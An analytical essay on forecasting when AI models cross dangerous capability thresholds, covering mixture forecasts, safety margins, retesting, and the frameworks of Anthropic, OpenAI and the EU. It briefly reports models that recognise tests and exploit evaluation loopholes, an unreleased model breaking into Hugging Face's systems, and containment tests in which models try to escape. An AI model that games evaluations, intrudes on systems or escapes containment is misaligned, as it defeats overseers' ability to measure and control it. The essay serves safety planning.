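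Much less is known about the second surprise. AISI identifies no new method behind the two models and says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its tests can't measure the size of the break. The longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, because without the limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a task length. AISI adds that its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

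Neither record contains a clear case of a new idea causing models to cross a threshold. A forecaster will overestimate how often shifts cause trouble if she treats both surprises as paradigm shifts, but she will be too confident in her trend line if she ignores the surprises.

### Adding a shift to the forecast

A forecaster can allow for a shift without naming its date by adding a second route to the threshold. Suppose she wants the chance that a model will cross some threshold within three years, and starts with these numbers:

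- a 20% chance that models cross on the present trend alone
- a 43% chance of a paradigm shift, the base rate since 2010
- a 30% chance that a shift, if one comes, is enough to carry a model across in the time left.

The 20% and the 30% are invented for the example. The second route has a chance of 0.43 × 0.30, or about 13%. If the two routes are independent, the chance that neither leads to a crossing is 0.80 × 0.87, or 70%, so the chance of a crossing is 30%. In symbols, with *p* for the trend, *q* for the shift and *s* for the chance that a shift is enough, it is

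1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *qs*).

The disputed base rate makes less difference here than one might expect. With the 18% chance of a shift from the record since 1950, the answer is 24%. With 45%, which allows for uncertainty about the rate since 2010, it is 31%. The effect of a shift can matter more:

| Chance that a shift is enough | If a shift has an 18% chance | If 43% | If 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 23% | 24% |
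| 30% | 24% | 30% | 31% |
| 60% | 29% | 41% | 42% |

A forecaster might therefore do better to spend her time on the effect of a shift than on the base rate, because she can at least tie the effect to something measurable, the distance between today's models and the threshold.

The date still affects the calculation indirectly, because a shift in the last month of the three years would hardly have time to matter. Suppose a new method needs a year to have its effect. At the steady rate behind the 43% figure, the chance of a shift in the first two years is 31%. So about 73% of the shifts that come within the three years come early enough. If 41% of those early shifts are large enough, the chance that a shift is enough, given that one comes, is 30%, as in the example.

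The two routes are also probably not independent. If models get close to the threshold on the old trend, even a small shift will carry them past it, so the two routes will tend to succeed together. But if progress stalls, developers may look harder for a new method, which could make a shift more likely just when the trend falls short. With the same three numbers, the probability could be anywhere from 20%, if a shift is only ever enough when the trend would have been enough anyway, to 33%, if the two routes never succeed together.

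Whether the seven-point difference matters depends on the costs. Suppose early safeguards cost £10 million and would prevent a £100 million loss if a model crossed the threshold within three years. The expected loss without them is £24 million on the lower base rate and £31 million on the higher one, so the developer should build them in either case. The base rate changes the decision only if the loss would be between about £32 million and £41 million, and few dangerous capabilities are likely to cause a loss in such a narrow range.

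Deutsch would object that a base rate for unknown ideas is prophecy, however carefully someone calculates it. A planner who agrees with him can leave the chance of a shift unspecified. The chance of a crossing is 20% if no shift comes and 44% if one does, so the overall chance lies between these figures. She still has to estimate how a shift would affect the chance of a crossing, but she can check whether her plan depends on how likely a shift is.

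*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends a similar approach. Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would be very serious. People could prepare for a sudden shift in AI in the same way. But an agency can't prepare for every plausible disaster, and to choose among them it needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

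### Counting the same shift twice

The 20% in the example is meant to exclude new paradigms. If the forecaster gets it from a trend line that runs through past shifts, the line already includes some of their effect, and she counts that effect twice when she adds the second route.

In an invented example, an index rises by six points a year from small improvements, and a shift adds another 15 points at once every five years on average. Over several decades the index rises by nine points a year, so extending that trend gives a forecast of 27 points for the next three years. Adding three-fifths of 15 points as an allowance for shifts in those three years would raise the forecast to 36, but that counts the shifts twice, because the long-run trend already includes them.

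Using the line alone avoids double counting and gives the right average, but it can still mislead a developer. Models would gain only 18 points in three years without a shift, and 33 with one shift. If the threshold is 30 points away, a forecast from the line alone puts models just short of it, while the double count puts them well past it. The actual chance of crossing is 45%, because models cross only if at least one shift occurs.

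The error can change the mixture forecast by as much as the whole dispute over the base rate does. Suppose the chance of crossing without a new shift is actually 12%, and the forecaster got 20% only because she fitted her trend line to data that included the arrival of reasoning models. Her forecast should then be 23% instead of 30%.

One remedy is to fit the trend to a period without a shift and add the allowance for shifts separately. AISI's trend since late 2024 comes close to this, though its slope still reflects gains from scaling up reasoning training. A forecaster who includes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in that trend should not also use them as evidence for more frequent shifts. If she leaves them out as an isolated break, she has to allow for such breaks elsewhere, or her forecast will assume that they can't happen again.

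### Safety margins

A developer can also protect itself with rules that don't depend on forecasting the date. One such rule is to start work on safeguards when a model comes within a set distance of the threshold. That distance should be large enough to cover ordinary progress while the work is done, plus a jump.

With a threshold of 140 on Epoch's index and safeguards that take a year, the size of the margin determines whether the safeguards are ready in time. With a margin of six points, one year's ordinary growth, the developer would have started work when a model passed 134. The early versions of o1 were the first to do so, in September 2024, so the safeguards would have been ready in September 2025, nine months after the full o1 passed 140. With another eleven points added for a jump, the developer would have started at 123. GPT-4 was above that in March 2023, so the safeguards would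 have been ready by March 2024, nine months before they were needed.

This example relies on hindsight, because nobody in 2023 knew that the next jump would be about eleven points. The larger margin would also have made the developer pay for the work more than two years before May 2025, when the forecaster who extended the trend would have advised starting. If no shift had come, the developer would have spent that money far too soon. And if the next jump is larger than the last, as Rescher's view of science allows, even this margin will be too small.

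### When to test again

The margin also has to cover progress between tests. If the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold in a year but about 1.6-fold in three months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that annual assessments will be too slow if AI changes as fast as some forecasters expect in the late 2020s. It recommends tracking many indicators at once, as financial traders do, using systems that can detect sudden breaks as well as extend trends. It also suggests fixed triggers for revising plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own.

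Testing at fixed intervals is not enough, because a new method can arrive the day after a test. Developers should also test again whenever they change how they train a model, even if the change takes little extra compute. A rule based only on training compute could have missed reasoning models, since the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's pretrained model into R1 used little compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training.

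An even smaller change, such as a new version of a model under the same name, can also bring a new capability. AISI tests whether models can carry out many-step attacks on simulated company networks. No model had got through the harder of its two networks until a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI also found that performance on these networks would probably keep improving beyond the 100 million tokens it allowed, so a model that is safe with few tokens may be unsafe with more.

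This arrangement can fail if it uses the wrong measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to set shared limits on AI capabilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Used alone, it would have missed most of the last paradigm shift. OpenAI proposes to combine it with other evaluations, which helps if they cover abilities that a new method might improve.

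Forecasts, like tests, need to be renewed. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* reports on a survey that was still open when OpenAI announced o3, and people who submitted forecasts afterwards generally expected faster progress. People can therefore react quickly to a new method once somebody has shown its results. A developer that asks for forecasts only once a year misses these quick updates.

### Safeguards that are ready early

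Tests can also miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This approach means that a developer adds safeguards when it can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, without waiting for proof that it is above. Some harmless models will therefore get safeguards, and the laboratory trial suggests that this may have happened in 2025.

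Other safeguards work whenever a shift comes and whichever method causes it. A firm that sells synthetic DNA, for example, can check customers and orders without knowing how anyone trained the model that helped a customer. Williams and colleagues asked experts to imagine that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a major epidemic was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if the law required DNA suppliers to make these checks and AI companies made their models' safeguards harder to bypass. These are guesses about a situation that has never occurred, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

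### What the companies' frameworks require

A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had an explicit margin: the company could release a model with its ordinary protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The version in effect since July 2026 instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, because Anthropic says it can't specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. If a new method arrives, such an argument can cover a danger that a fixed test would miss. But developers need time to write the argument and have it checked, and a sudden jump in capabilities leaves little time for that.

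The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding and would probably include security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone, since competitors with weaker protections might move ahead. If a shift gave several companies' models this capability at once, the protections Anthropic has promised would therefore fall short of those it recommends.

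A model can reach another of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that automates research, by being able to replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also count a doubling in the rate of AI progress, if automation plausibly caused much of it. If ordinary progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute each year, a doubled rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. A new training method found by people could double the rate without meeting this second test, although the other dangerous abilities would arrive just as quickly as if automation had caused the doubling. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is close to meeting the test, but its range includes values above and below a doubling.

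OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of danger. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level. A model that jumped from below High to Critical in one training run would have needed safeguards that nobody had defined.

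In cyber, the jump was smaller, because OpenAI had already rated earlier models High. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. But the first serious incident had come in July, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading, that model already met the Critical definition. The wording leaves room for doubt, since a Critical model must find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and a margin is of little use if people can't agree where the threshold is.

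Changes to the thresholds also make forecasts hard to score. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that asked which of OpenAI's risk levels AI models would exceed by the end of 2025. Models had exceeded two of them when OpenAI replaced its categories in April 2025, so parts of the question could not be answered.

After the Hugging Face incident, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, says that the company now evaluates both models and safeguards during research, during internal use and after release, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Containing models during training suits a shift with no date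 much better than a check before release, because the containment is in place before anyone knows what a training run will produce. It would fail if a new method made a model good enough to escape, so OpenAI has its strongest existing models try to break out, though their attempts can't show what a much stronger model could do.

### The European code

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it define tiers of risk, leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and run lighter evaluations at trigger points during a model's life. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar structure, with tiers for cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and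 loss of control.

The code also calls for developers to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to state their assumptions, so a mixture forecast would qualify. A trend line would also qualify if the developer justified it, but a sudden shift would make its estimate too late. The trigger points have a similar weakness, because developers choose them. If a company tests again only after a set amount of time or training compute, a new method that needs little compute could take its model into a higher tier between tests.
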